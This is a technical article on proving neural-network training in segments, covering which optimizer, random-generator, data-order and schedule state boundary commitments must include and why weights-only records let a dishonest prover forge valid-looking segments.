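# Committing to optimizer state, data order and schedules when a training run is proved in segments

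## Why training is proved in segments, and what passes between them

A proof of training is evidence that a particular training procedure produced a particular set of neural-network weights. The prover claims to have followed the procedure, and the verifier checks the claim. A client who pays a cloud provider to adapt a language model may need such a proof because the client cannot see whether the provider skipped updates or changed the agreed settings. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) addresses this case. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), an early scheme of this kind, addresses ownership disputes and untrusted workers. Users of an openly released model may want to rule out undisclosed training data. For these users, *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model of 1.6 billion parameters whose every training step outsiders can rerun.

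Provers and verifiers usually split a long training run into segments, which are stretches of consecutive steps that they prove or audit as one unit. A boundary is the point where one segment ends and the next begins. Whether the segments can be shown to form a single run depends on what the prover records at each boundary.

### A training step and a checkpoint

Training changes a model's weights a little at a time. At each step the computer draws a batch, which is a small group of training examples, runs the model on it and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. It then computes the gradient: for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew. The update moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest method, stochastic gradient descent, the new weights are

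W_i = W_{i−1} − η · g_i

where W_{i−1} stands for the weights before step i, g_i for the gradient on that step's batch, and η for the learning rate, which scales the move. A weight of 0.50 with a gradient of 0.20 and a learning rate of 0.1 becomes 0.48.

Language models need a more elaborate update rule. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) writes it as a function of the current weights, the gradient, a learning rate that varies from step to step, and the state of the optimizer, which is the algorithm that computes the update. In the common optimizer AdamW, that state includes the optimizer moments, which are running averages of each weight's past gradients and of their squares. Two runs with identical weights but different moments will therefore have different weights after the next step, even if they use the same batch. The training state is everything the next step depends on besides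 the fixed program and dataset, so it includes the weights, the moments, and such things as the position in the data. Xia and colleagues accordingly treat a step as a transition from one complete training state to another.

A checkpoint is a copy of the run that the trainer saves at some step. It may contain only the weights, which are enough to use the model, or the whole training state, which the trainer needs to continue exactly as if the run had never stopped.

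### Why long runs are cut up

Training is proved in segments mainly because repeating or proving a whole run in sequence would take too long. The OPEN-1B run took 80,957 steps and kept 48 GPUs busy for 27.8 days, so a single GPU of the same type would need more than three and a half years to repeat it. Donaghy and colleagues regard replay on one machine as infeasible and ask many auditors to check individual steps instead. Cryptographic proofs take even more computation. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) introduced a proof system called Kaizen. Liang and colleagues put its proving time at about 15 minutes per step on the image-recognition network VGG-11. At that rate, proving 80,957 steps one after another would take about 2.3 years, even though VGG-11 is much smaller than a modern language model.

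Once the prover has saved the state at each segment boundary, different machines can check different segments at the same time, and a verifier with little money can check a random sample. If cheating is rare, the sample has to be large. Xia and colleagues calculate that an auditor who checks 10 steps out of 200 has a 5% chance of hitting a single bad step, and about a 41% chance of hitting at least one if ten are bad.

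But shorter segments need more storage, because more states have to be saved. OPEN-1B keeps two bytes for each weight and four for each of its two moments, or roughly 16 gigabytes per checkpoint. It saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, which took about 13 terabytes, whereas saving one at every step would have taken about 1.3 petabytes. In *SciCheck*, a scheme for verifying training in scientific work (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the prover commits to the checkpoints of one epoch (one pass through the data), keeps those the verifier selects and deletes the others. This cut storage by a factor of between 5 and 17 on small test models.

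Other boundaries come with the training plan. The OPEN-1B recipe raises the batch size after 4 billion tokens and again after 360 billion, and developers often start from the weights of an earlier run. Jia and colleagues require a separate proof for those weights, because otherwise a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and present the result as original work. Boundaries can also be unplanned. Engineering problems broke the OPEN-1B run into seven contiguous pieces, each of which restarted from a saved checkpoint, so a scheme that works only for uninterrupted training would have been of little use for that run.

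### Commitments

The verifier needs assurance that the state the prover shows today is the one the prover recorded at the time. A commitment, which is a short value that fixes a piece of data, provides this assurance. It is binding if the prover cannot later produce different data that match it, and hiding if it reveals nothing about the data.

A cryptographic hash function is the usual example. It turns a file of any length into a short string, and a secure one makes it infeasible to find two files with the same string. A prover who publishes the hash of a checkpoint is bound to that checkpoint, because altering even one weight yields a different hash. A bare hash hides poorly, though, when the data are easy to guess. OPEN-1B's random seed was 42, and anyone who saw a hash of that number alone could recover it by hashing small integers until one matched. The remedy is to mix in a long random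 value, called a salt, before hashing. Xia and colleagues compute

c = BLAKE3(B ‖ ω)

where B is the record for one step, ω a secret salt of 256 random bits, ‖ the joining of the two, and BLAKE3 the hash function.

In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for auditing outsourced training, the provider posts commitments to its saved states before a draw decides which intervals the auditors will examine. A provider who knew the draw first could repair only those intervals. Commitments alone don't show that the saved states came from training. A prover can compute a valid hash of a checkpoint that no training produced, so the verifier still has to check the computation between one commitment and the next.

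### Two ways to check a segment

The direct way to check a segment is to replay it. The verifier obtains the training state at the start of the segment, confirms that it matches the commitment, runs the same steps on the same batches, and compares the result with the committed end state. The two may not match exactly, even if the training was done as claimed, because computers round after each addition. The order in which a GPU adds a long list of numbers therefore affects the last digits of the sum, and different GPUs use different orders. Jia and colleagues accept an end state within a set distance of the recorded one. Xia and colleagues require identical bits, which they obtain on matching hardware and software. Donaghy and colleagues also obtain identical bits across different kinds of processor, but their training ran about five times slower than an optimized equivalent. Replay also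 requires disclosing the model and the training batches to the verifier.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids that disclosure. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a way for a prover to convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The prover translates the training steps into a large system of arithmetic constraints, fills in the secret values (the witness, which here includes weights, data and intermediate results), and generates a proof that the constraints hold. The verifier checks the proof, usually with far less computation than the prover needed to make it. Such a system should be complete, so that an honest prover succeeds, and sound, so that a false claim passes with only negligible probability. *ZKBoost* (2026), a system for decision-tree models, uses a stronger form of soundness,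 under which a prover who passes must possess a dataset from which the declared algorithm derives the model.

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that proving training is much harder than proving a single use of a model, because training is long, often randomized and carries state from step to step. Provers can combine the proofs of individual steps into one certificate for a whole run, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). The proof guarantees only what its constraints cover, so even a flawless proof does not establish the optimizer's starting state unless the constraints fix it.

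### The chain

Commitments and segment checks combine into a simple structure:

C_0 → segment 1 → C_1 → segment 2 → C_2 → … → segment n → C_n

C_0 commits to the declared starting point. The check on segment 1 shows that the declared steps lead from the data committed in C_0 to the data committed in C_1. Segment 2 must then start from exactly C_1, and so on until C_n, which the verifier matches against the released model. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) links individual training steps in the same way. Each record holds short fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state before and after the update, and the "after" values must equal the next record's "before" values.

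A protocol can easily omit the links between segments. The SciCheck protocol, as its designers acknowledge, does not require the committed segments to form one continuous run that ends at the submitted model. A scientist could train one model honestly, commit to its segments, and submit a different one.

If every segment passes, every link holds and the commitments cover the whole training state, the verifier may conclude that the declared training program, applied to the committed data from the declared start, produced these weights. A later section sets out the further conditions for inferring a valid run from valid segments. An audit that checks only a sample of intervals supports a weaker conclusion. Xia and colleagues claim only that the intervals they checked agree with the records.

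Even a complete chain does not show whether the data or the procedure was any good. A prover who commits to a poisoned dataset and then trains on it faithfully will pass, and Xia and colleagues place such poisoning outside their threat model. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit does not remove a model's biases, though auditors do learn exactly which data was used. Nguyen and colleagues' scheme does not cover how a scientist chose the procedure, so someone may try fifty configurations in private and submit the one with the best results. Liang and colleagues instead prove how well a committed model scores on test sequences that the auditor picks afterwards. The work required for that proof does not depend on the length of training, but the proof does not show the verifier how the weights were produced.

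### When the link covers only the weights

If each C_i commits only to the weights, the check on segment i+1 establishes only that the declared steps lead from the old weights to the new ones for some optimizer state, some point in the learning-rate schedule and some position in the data. The prover can choose these three values, and can choose them again at each of the n − 1 boundaries in a run of n segments. Each segment can therefore be valid on its own even if no continuous run produced them all.

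Suppose the next gradient for the weight at 0.48 is again 0.20. If the declared schedule has lowered the learning rate to 0.01 by this point, the correct new weight is 0.478. A prover who starts the segment with the old rate of 0.1 gets 0.46. Both calculations start from 0.48 and apply the update rule correctly, so a verifier who compares only the weights at the boundary has no grounds to reject the second.

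The repair that Nguyen and colleagues suggest for SciCheck has the same problem. Their record for a segment contains the weights and the optimizer state at its start, but only the weights at its end, and they propose to check that the end weights of each segment match the start weights of the next. That check would stop a prover from splicing in a different model, but not from committing to invented optimizer moments at the start of a segment. Replay would not expose them either, because the verifier would load the same invented moments and arrive at the same end weights.

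Jia and colleagues' 2021 algorithm saves the weights at regular intervals, but not the optimizer state. It also logs which examples each step used and keeps learning-rate schedules and optimizer specifications as metadata. That is nearly everything needed to replay plain stochastic gradient descent, because each update depends only on the weights, the batch and the learning rate. With an optimizer that keeps moments, the update also depends on those moments, and later designs treat leaving them out as an opening for attack. Liu and Sharma's security analysis lists swapping the optimizer state as one of three ways to slip an invalid update into their record.

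Xia and colleagues write that "a model-only snapshot is insufficient." To test a fuller record, they copied the records of an honest run, altering AdamW's average of past gradients in one copy and the data position in another. They then recomputed the hashes so that each forged record was internally consistent. Their verifier rejected both forgeries because it could compare the complete training state recorded at the segment boundary with the state its own replay had reached.

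## Everything the next training step depends on

The contents of a complete training state depend on the optimizer, the number formats, the architecture and how the trainer spreads the work over machines. A boundary record must commit to any value that affects later steps or the released model, unless the verifier can recompute it from the training program, the dataset and the rest of the record. The record must therefore commit to the optimizer moments, but it can omit a learning rate that follows a fixed formula, because the step count determines it.

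### Two update rules and what they carry forward

Plain stochastic gradient descent carries only the weights from one step to the next. With momentum, the optimizer also keeps a buffer b, which is a decaying sum of past gradients. PyTorch's *SGD*, a documentation page for a widely used training library, gives this update:

b_t = μ · b_{t−1} + (1 − τ) · g_t

W_t = W_{t−1} − η_t · b_t

As before, W, g and η are the weights, gradient and learning rate. The momentum factor μ is often 0.9, and the dampening τ is zero by default. At the first step, PyTorch sets b_1 equal to g_1. With weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, the optimizer first adds λ · W_{t−1} to the gradient, where λ is a small constant. W and b carry over to the next step, but the gradient is no longer needed.

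In the earlier example a weight moved from 0.50 to 0.48 on a gradient of 0.20, which would leave 0.20 in the buffer. If the next gradient is also 0.20 and μ is 0.9, the buffer becomes 0.38 and the weight 0.442. A trainer who lost the buffer and started with an empty one would get a weight of 0.46.

The buffer's meaning also depends on when the learning rate is applied. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, multiply each gradient by the learning rate before adding it to the buffer, whereas PyTorch multiplies the whole buffer afterwards. Both conventions give the same weights while the learning rate is constant. If it drops from 0.1 to 0.01 before the second step of the example, PyTorch's convention gives a weight of 0.4762 and the other gives 0.46. The training program has to specify the convention because a committed buffer is ambiguous without it.

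The same 2017 paper introduced AdamW. In the form that appears in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw*, one step is:

m_t = β₁ · m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁) · g_t

v_t = β₂ · v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂) · g_t²

m̂_t = m_t / (1 − β₁^t)

v̂_t = v_t / (1 − β₂^t)

W_t = W_{t−1} − η_t · λ · W_{t−1} − η_t · m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε)

The optimizer moments m and v are running averages that start at zero. The constants β₁ and β₂ (0.9 and 0.999 by default) set how slowly the influence of past gradients decays in these averages. β₁^t is β₁ to the power t, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. All operations apply to each weight separately.

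The third and fourth lines are the bias correction. *On the Convergence of Continuous-Time AdamW* (2026) explains that the correction is needed because the averages start at zero, which makes their early values too small. After one step, m is only a tenth of the gradient, and dividing m by 1 − 0.9 restores the full gradient.

The weights W, the moments m and v, and the step count t carry over from one AdamW step to the next, so all four must be saved. The corrected values m̂ and v̂ do not need saving. If the gradient has been steady for thousands of steps and a restart keeps m and v but resets t to 1, the next update is only about 32% of its proper size.

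PyTorch's Adam optimizer keeps a separate step count for each parameter tensor (an array of weights). The counts can differ because the optimizer skips tensors that received no gradient, and some runs unfreeze layers partway through. AMSGrad, a variant of Adam, also stores the largest value so far of v, the running average of squared gradients, for each weight.

### Number formats

Large models usually train in mixed precision. GPUs do most of the computation in 16-bit or smaller formats, for speed, while the optimizer updates a 32-bit copy of the weights, called the master weights. *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017) showed that this copy preserves small updates. In the 16-bit format FP16, rounding can erase an update when the weight is at least 2,048 times larger than the update. In the paper's test on a Mandarin speech model, updating the 16-bit weights directly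 caused an 80% relative loss in accuracy.

Developers often release only the rounded weights, and many master copies round to the same release. A bfloat16 number has half as many bits as a 32-bit number, so roughly 65,000 master values round to each released value. A verifier can confirm that a committed master copy rounds to the released model but cannot recover the master copy from the release. Some runs have no master copy. The OPEN-1B checkpoints described earlier hold two bytes per weight, and Malik (2026), in *Where Should Optimizer State Live?*, also trained bfloat16 weights directly. Malik added random noise before rounding to preserve small updates on average, so the noise generator is part of the training state.

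FP16 turns very small gradients into zeros, so trainers multiply the loss by a large factor and divide the gradients by it afterwards. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives 65,536 as a common default. A constant factor is part of the training program. A dynamic scaler lowers the factor when a gradient overflows and raises it after enough steps without overflow, so the current factor and the count of those steps are both part of the training state. Bfloat16 covers the same range as 32-bit floats, so it needs no scaler.

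An overflow usually makes the trainer skip the update as well. This happened ten times while training the plant-health classifier that *CropCop* (2026) describes, and the optimizer state did not advance. The number of batches drawn can therefore differ from the number of updates made, so a single counter can't always track both.

Eight-bit formats need a scaling factor for each tensor. NVIDIA's *FP8 Delayed Scaling* describes a method that derives the factor from the largest absolute value in a window of recent steps, 1,024 by default. One outlier can affect rounding a thousand steps later, so the record should include the window. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes computing the factor from the current values instead, which leaves no history to save.

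### Schedules, averages and routers

Most learning-rate schedulers need only the step count and the base rate. *SOLAR* (2026) describes one that sets rates during the run with a controller trained by reinforcement learning, so later rates depend on the controller's state. Schedules can also act outside the optimizer. In *Motif 3* (2026), a language model with about 314 billion parameters, a multiplier inside each layer falls from 2 to 1 during pretraining, so the same weights give different outputs and gradients at different points in the run.

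Other values don't affect later gradients but change the released model. Some trainers keep a running average of the weights and release that average. Batch-normalization layers, common in image models, keep running means and variances of their inputs for use after training. A prover who altered any of these values at a segment boundary would change the released model, even though every later weight update would still be correct. The program should treat updates to these values as part of the training step.

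Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. To balance the load across experts, some models give each expert a bias that affects which tokens it receives. The training software adjusts this bias without using gradients (*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, 2026), so a record that covers only the parameters the optimizer updates would omit it.

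### Many machines, random numbers and data

Splitting a run across machines creates more state. Workers may compress their gradients before exchanging them, and in many schemes each worker stores what the compression left out and adds it back at the next step. This error-feedback buffer can be as large as the gradient and differs between workers. *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) offers a mode that delays each update by one step to save time, so one gradient may not yet have been applied when a segment ends.

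When connections between sites are slow, groups of machines may train separately for many steps before an outer optimizer combines their changes. Between combinations, the state includes the outer optimizer's momentum, the weights from the last combination, and each group's own weights and moments. A boundary right after a combination needs much less state. Similarly, CropCop's developers wrote checkpoints only after a completed optimizer step, so there was no partly accumulated gradient to save.

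Training uses random numbers for data augmentation, dropout (which switches off random parts of the network) and sometimes rounding. Each process may have several generators. KempnerForge, a training framework from the Kempner Institute, saves the states of four: Python's, NumPy's, and PyTorch's CPU and GPU generators. Helper processes that load data have their own generators, which stay reproducible only if the number of helper processes does not change, according to the Kempner Institute's *Train state*.

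The data position can be a single number if the program declares the order of examples in advance. Pipelines that prepare data during training must save more state. *Zephon* (2026) describes a loader that resumes by rerunning the chunks of data that were partway through the pipeline and dropping the records it had already delivered. Its checkpoint merges the state of all the parallel streams, because a worker may take over a stream it did not handle before when training restarts on a different number of GPUs.

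### Reinforcement-learning stages

In a reinforcement-learning stage, the model generates answers, or rollouts, and learns from their scores. The loss often penalizes drift from a reference policy, usually an earlier copy of the model. The prover can commit to that copy once if it never changes, but must commit to the current version at each segment boundary if the trainer refreshes it. Many setups also normalize rewards with a running mean and spread, and some train a second network to predict rewards, which has its own weights and optimizer moments.

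*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the learner, which updates the weights, and the workers that generate rollouts hold different states and may advance at different speeds. At a segment boundary, a buffer may hold answers that the learner has not yet used, some of them generated with older weights. The learner's state alone then doesn't determine the next batch, so the record must also cover those answers, their scores, and any values from the model that generated them that are used to compute the loss, such as the probability it gave each token.

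### How other optimizers change the list

Malik compared several optimizers on one mixture-of-experts model with 6.78 billion parameters. AdamW's two moments took 50.6 gibibytes (units of 2^30 bytes). Muon needed roughly half as much because it keeps only one momentum buffer per weight matrix, which it transforms before each update. But Muon is usually combined with another optimizer. Motif 3's developers, for example, used AdamW for the embeddings, the output layer and all vectors. The program must therefore specify which rule applies to which tensor, and the record must contain both kinds of state.

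Adafactor replaces v with one average per row and one per column. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, these take 32 kilobytes instead of 64 megabytes, and without momentum the optimizer state for the whole model took about 12 megabytes. The step count t matters more than in AdamW. In the implementation Malik used, the counterpart of β₂ is 1 − t^(−0.8), which is zero at t = 1, so setting the step count back to 1 would erase the saved averages at the next step.

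Shampoo-type optimizers keep two square matrices of gradient statistics for each weight matrix. For a square weight matrix, the two together are twice its size. Inverting them takes a lot of computation, so trainers usually do it only once every several steps and reuse the result in between. That result is also part of the state, unless the segment boundary falls just before a new inversion. Eight-bit optimizers store the moments as short codes with a scale for each block of values. The record needs both the codes and the scales exactly as stored, because converting the moments to 32 bits and compressing them again could change them slightly.

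### How large the state is

*ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual accounting for AdamW-type optimizers in mixed precision. Each parameter needs four bytes for the master weight and four for each of the two moments, or twelve in total, compared with two for the 16-bit weight. A 7-billion-parameter model therefore has 14 gigabytes of 16-bit weights and 84 gigabytes of master weights and moments. At 1 trillion parameters, the figures are 2 and 12 terabytes.

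Checkpoints often also contain the 16-bit copy, which is why *LLMTailor* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives their size as at least seven times that of the 16-bit model. A boundary record can omit that copy, since rounding the master weights reproduces it. DeepSeek-V3's developers stored the moments in bfloat16, which reduces the total from twelve bytes per parameter to eight, or 56 gigabytes for the smaller model and 8 terabytes for the larger.

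A 256-bit hash of this state takes only 32 bytes, but the prover has to read the whole state to compute it. The prover also has to keep the state for as long as a verifier may ask for a replay.

### What current frameworks save

Training programs already save much of this state so they can resume after a crash. PyTorch's optimizer file contains the moments and settings such as the learning rate, but not the weights. When loading the file, PyTorch matches moments to weights by their order, "WITHOUT additional verification" according to its documentation. A boundary record should therefore name the weight tensor each moment belongs to.

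PyTorch Lightning's *Saving and loading checkpoints (basic)* says a checkpoint contains everything needed to restore a model, but its list of contents omits the state of random generators. KempnerForge saves that state from only one process and copies it to all the others on loading, which erases any differences between the processes' generators. KempnerForge's standard training script also doesn't save the data loader's state, so a resumed run may repeat some batches. A verifier following the declared data order would then reach different weights. The developers consider the repetition acceptable for most pretraining, and they are probably right about model quality.

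All four systems in the table save the weights, the optimizer state and the scheduler.

| System | Loss-scaler state | Random generators | Data position |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch Lightning | yes | not listed | only if the data module keeps state |
| KempnerForge, standard script (Kempner Institute) | not listed | four, from one process | no |
| *SOLAR* | yes | a set for each process | yes |
| *CropCop* | yes | yes | epoch and sample offset |

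CropCop's checkpoints also contain the running weight average and a fingerprint of the configuration, which would reveal a change of settings between sessions.

Default settings and software updates can remove state too. AMD's *Checkpoint management* documents a framework in which the last save of a run contains only the model unless the user changes a setting, so anyone who extends the run later has no optimizer moments to start from. NVIDIA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes a checkpoint entry whose name changed between versions of the Transformer Engine library. Unless the user renames the entry by hand, the newer version resets the 8-bit scaling factors for attention layers to one and their histories to zero.

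### Testing whether the state is complete

A trainer can find omissions by experiment. One run makes 2N steps without a stop. Another starts from the same state, makes N steps, saves, loads the file in a new process and makes N more. If T stands for one training step and S_0 for the starting state, the requirement is

T^{2N}(S_0) = T^N(load(save(T^N(S_0))))

The process must be new because values left in memory could hide a gap in the file. The comparison should cover every bit of the final state, since a run resumed from the wrong state can still end with similar losses. Sun and colleagues built a checkpoint for a 7-billion-parameter model from the odd layers of one checkpoint and the even layers of the next, saved 50 steps later. Training resumed from this mixture and ended with a training loss of 1.58 and an evaluation loss of 1.60, the same as the original run.

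Before the test, the trainer should make the uninterrupted run twice. If the two runs differ, floating-point variation is the likely cause, and it would mask a small omission. SOLAR's developers deliberately raised the learning rate eightfold, restored a checkpoint and came within 3 × 10⁻⁷ of the reference run. Matching hashes showed that the restored run had drawn the same examples. The remaining difference may be only rounding, but a tolerance of that size can't rule out a small omission.

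When the test fails, hashing each component right after loading and again after one step helps locate the fault. In the forum thread *Save random generator states and resume training for DDP*, a PyTorch user had saved four generator states on every process and still got a different training curve after resuming. Another user suspected that some code was drawing random numbers between the load and the first shuffle. The first user doubted this because the data loader shuffles with its own generator.

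N should be chosen so that the stop falls in the middle of an epoch and the second half is long enough for a lost value to have an effect. For instance, losing the count of overflow-free steps changes nothing until the loss scaler is next due to raise its factor. Rare events such as overflows need a separate test in which the trainer forces one. Passing these tests shows only that the saved file is complete. A prover could save everything but publish a hash of the weights alone, so the verifier also has to check that the commitments cover every value the loading code reads.

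## When valid segments add up to one run

If every boundary record commits to the complete training state, a verifier who has accepted all the segments can conclude that they form one run. This conclusion depends on several assumptions, and the prover can cheat if any of them fails.

### Training as a repeated function

Let S_t stand for the complete training state after t steps. For a given training program and dataset, one step is a function F that turns each state into the next:

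S_{t+1} = F(S_t)

F^n means n steps in a row. Thirty steps lead to the same state as ten steps followed by twenty (F^30(S) = F^20(F^10(S))). A trainer can therefore cut a run anywhere, as long as the later part starts from exactly the state where the earlier part ended.

F must give exactly one result for each state. Random numbers must come from a generator whose state is part of S, the data position must determine the batch, and the program must specify the arithmetic, including rounding.

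Liu and Sharma use a similar model in *Training Witnesses*. Their step f(θ, s, d) = (θ′, s′) takes the weights θ, a state s that holds the optimizer's values and the schedule, and a batch d, with random seeds in s or d. Because each batch is an outside input, a chain of valid steps establishes which batches the trainer used, but not that a declared rule chose them. With F, the data position and the committed dataset determine the batch, so the prover cannot choose it.

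### What one segment proof establishes

A commitment to a state has the form C = Com(S; r), where r is a salt. To open C, the prover produces a state and a salt that give C. For a segment of n steps with commitment C_in at its start and C_out at its end, the claim is:

The prover knows states A and B and salts r and r′ such that Com(A; r) = C_in, Com(B; r′) = C_out and F^n(A) = B.

The verifier sees the two commitments, the number of steps, the hash of the program and the commitment to the dataset. In a zero-knowledge proof, A and B stay hidden.

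The prover has to prove that it knows these states, because proving only that they exist is almost worthless. A hash is far shorter than a checkpoint, so a vast number of possible states share each hash, even though nobody can find two that do. For almost any two hashes, some pair of states n steps apart will match. Cryptographers therefore ask for a proof of knowledge, which means that an efficient algorithm, called an extractor, could recover A, B and the salts from any prover who convinces the verifier. Nobody runs the extractor in practice, but its existence is the reason to believe that the prover had the states. This problem doesn't arise in a replay, where the verifier receives A and computes B.

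### From segments to one run

Suppose a run has K segments, segment k takes n_k steps from C_{k−1} to C_k, and the verifier has accepted every segment. Let ε be the largest probability that a prover passes one segment check but extraction fails. Let δ be the probability that an efficient algorithm opens some commitment to two different states. The commitment is binding if δ is negligible. Lee and Seo define binding the same way in *On the Security of Nova Recursive Proof System*.

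1. **Extraction.** For each segment, the extractor recovers a state A_k that opens C_{k−1} and a state B_k that opens C_k, with F^{n_k}(A_k) = B_k. The probability of a failure anywhere is at most Kε.
2. **Matching.** C_k now has two openings: B_k from the segment before the boundary and A_{k+1} from the segment after it. If these states differed at any boundary, the extractors would have opened one commitment in two ways, which happens with probability at most δ. So A_{k+1} = B_k.
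3. **The start.** The verifier already knows the declared starting state S_0 and its opening of C_0. Binding forces A_1 to equal S_0 as well.
4. **Substitution.** B_1 is F^{n_1}(S_0). Since A_2 equals B_1, B_2 is F^{n_1+n_2}(S_0), and so on up to B_K = F^N(S_0), where N is the total number of steps.

The probability that the verifier accepts a false run is therefore at most Kε + δ. With a boundary every 100 steps, the OPEN-1B run would have 810 segments. If ε were 2⁻¹⁰⁰, Kε would still be below 2⁻⁹⁰, so the number of segments hardly matters for a cryptographic proof.

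It matters a great deal when the verifier only samples. Liu and Sharma's verifier compares fingerprints at every link, but in their experiments the protocol recomputed only 1% of the steps. A single false change to the optimizer state would escape that recomputation 99% of the time, and 460 such changes would all escape about 1% of the time. The substitution step also assumes exact equality, so a verifier who accepts end states within a tolerance needs a further argument about how the differences build up.

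Designers may give up binding for speed. Liu and Sharma fingerprint the optimizer state with a hash of T rounds, and a substituted state matches with probability at most about 2^−T. Their fingerprint of the weights is weaker because they multiply each weight matrix by a fixed, narrow matrix and hash the product, and many different weight matrices give the same product. Someone can change the weights without changing the fingerprint, though they have to alter many entries in the same row of a matrix. The protocol therefore relies on a trusted attestation program to keep the weights unchanged between steps. In the fast implementation, that program is an obfuscated virtual machine running alongside the trainer's own code, so the matching step holds for the weights only if the trainer can't tamper with the machine.

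### Incrementally verifiable computation

Cryptographers call the general problem incrementally verifiable computation. Valiant introduced it in *Incrementally Verifiable Computation or Proofs of Knowledge Imply Time/Space Efficiency* (2008) with the example of a computation that takes many human generations. Each generation runs the machine for a lifetime, then hands the next one the contents of the machine's memory and a proof that they are correct. In the formal definition, the machine always outputs its entire memory. For a training run, this rules out handing on the weights without the optimizer state.

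Valiant merges proofs instead of recording every past state, because that record would grow with every step. From a proof that state c_0 leads to c_1 and another that c_1 leads to c_2, the prover makes a single proof, no longer than either, that c_0 leads to c_2. The merged proof must establish that the prover has seen two convincing proofs, not just that such proofs exist, because short proofs of false statements also exist, though they are very hard to find. The construction therefore needs short proofs of knowledge with an efficient extractor, and Valiant calls the assumption that they exist very strong.

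Kothapalli, Setty and Tzialla, in *Nova*, describe a more efficient construction for computations of the form

z_{i+1} = F(z_i, ω_i)

Here z_i is the state that one step passes to the next, and ω_i is an input that the prover supplies at each step. A valid proof shows that the prover knows inputs ω_0 to ω_{n−1} that lead from z_0 to z_n. For training, the main design decision is which values to put in z and which in ω. Values in z stay linked throughout the run, while the prover can choose new values for ω at every step, subject only to F's checks. The optimizer moments therefore have to be in z, but a batch can safely be part of ω if F checks it against the committed dataset at the position stored in z.

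Each step of Nova also produces the value

hash(vk, i, z_0, z_i, U_i)

where vk identifies the program and U_i condenses the checks on all earlier steps into one. The next step continues only if its own inputs match this hash. The program, the step number, the starting state and the current state thus travel together from step to step, as they should in a boundary record. Recursive proof systems designed for training include Abbaszadeh and colleagues' Kaizen and the system that Li and Fan (2025), in *SUMMER*, built for recurrent networks.

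Recursion makes the security argument harder. The usual extractor works backwards from the last step, and Lee and Seo show that its running time more than doubles with each step it goes back. After 128 steps, the running time has grown by a factor of more than 2¹²⁸, and the argument no longer guarantees anything. They also built a variant of Nova that is provably secure for very short chains but forgeable for longer ones, which shows that security for short chains doesn't guarantee security for long ones. They know of no such attack on Nova itself, and prove it secure for much longer chains under idealized assumptions about what attackers can compute. *Security Bounds for Proof-Carrying Data from Straightline Extractors* (2023) notes that known recursive constructions lack analyses that practitioners could use to derive useful numerical bounds.

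With separate proofs for the K segments, each extractor runs independently, so the total extraction work grows linearly with K. But the verifier must check K proofs instead of one. If each segment proof is itself recursive, the difficulty of extracting from a recursive proof remains within each segment.

### What fails when the record covers only the weights

The gap in a weights-only record, described earlier, lies in the matching step of the argument. Split the state into the weights W and everything else, O. The claim for a segment is then weaker:

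The prover knows W and W′ that open C_in and C_out, and some O and O′, such that F^n(W, O) = (W′, O′).

Extraction still works, but the commitment's binding property now forces only the weights to agree at a boundary. In the notation of Kothapalli and colleagues, the optimizer state O has moved from z, the state passed between steps, to ω, the auxiliary input the prover supplies at each step.

A model with a single weight is enough to see the consequence. Let the loss be W²/2, so that the gradient equals W. The optimizer is gradient descent with momentum 0.9 and learning rate 0.1, and the run starts at W = 1 with an empty buffer:

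- Step 1: the buffer becomes 0.9 · 0 + 1 = 1, and the weight 1 − 0.1 · 1 = 0.9.
- Step 2: the buffer becomes 0.9 · 1 + 0.9 = 1.8, and the weight 0.9 − 0.1 · 1.8 = 0.72.
- Step 3: the buffer becomes 0.9 · 1.8 + 0.72 = 2.34, and the weight 0.72 − 0.1 · 2.34 = 0.486.

Now put a boundary after step 2 and commit only to the weight, 0.72. The prover may start the next segment with any buffer x, and step 3 gives

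W = 0.72 − 0.1 · (0.9x + 0.72) = 0.648 − 0.09x

| Buffer x at the boundary | Weight after step 3 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.486 | the honest result |
| 0 | 0.648 | as if the optimizer had been reset |
| −0.8 | 0.72 | the step changes nothing |
| 7.2 | 0 | the loss reaches its minimum in one step |
| −100 | 9.648 | the weight moves far from the minimum |

To reach a chosen weight W*, the prover sets x = (0.648 − W*)/0.09. Every row of the table passes the segment check. If the record also commits to the buffer, the prover can open that commitment only with x = 1.8.

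Published designs are not always clear on this point. The survey *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes current training proofs as certifying updates computed on "the committed data and weights", with no mention of the optimizer. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) commit to AdamW's moments and link them from step to step. But they define the digests used to combine step proofs in two ways, once as hashes of the weights alone and once as hashes of the previous digest, the update, the learning rate and some metadata. Neither definition includes the moments. An implementer who compared only these digests would leave the moments unconstrained wherever two proofs meet, so the verifier must also check the separate chain for the moments.

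### When part of the state can be left out

The composition argument gives an exact test for which values a record can omit. Let A now stand for the committed part of the state and O for the omitted part. Omitting O is safe if a fixed public rule g gives O = g(A) at every boundary an honest run can reach. The rule may also use the program and the dataset. The segment check must compute the starting O with this rule instead of accepting it from the prover. A then determines the complete state, (A, g(A)), so the composition argument holds with commitments to A alone.

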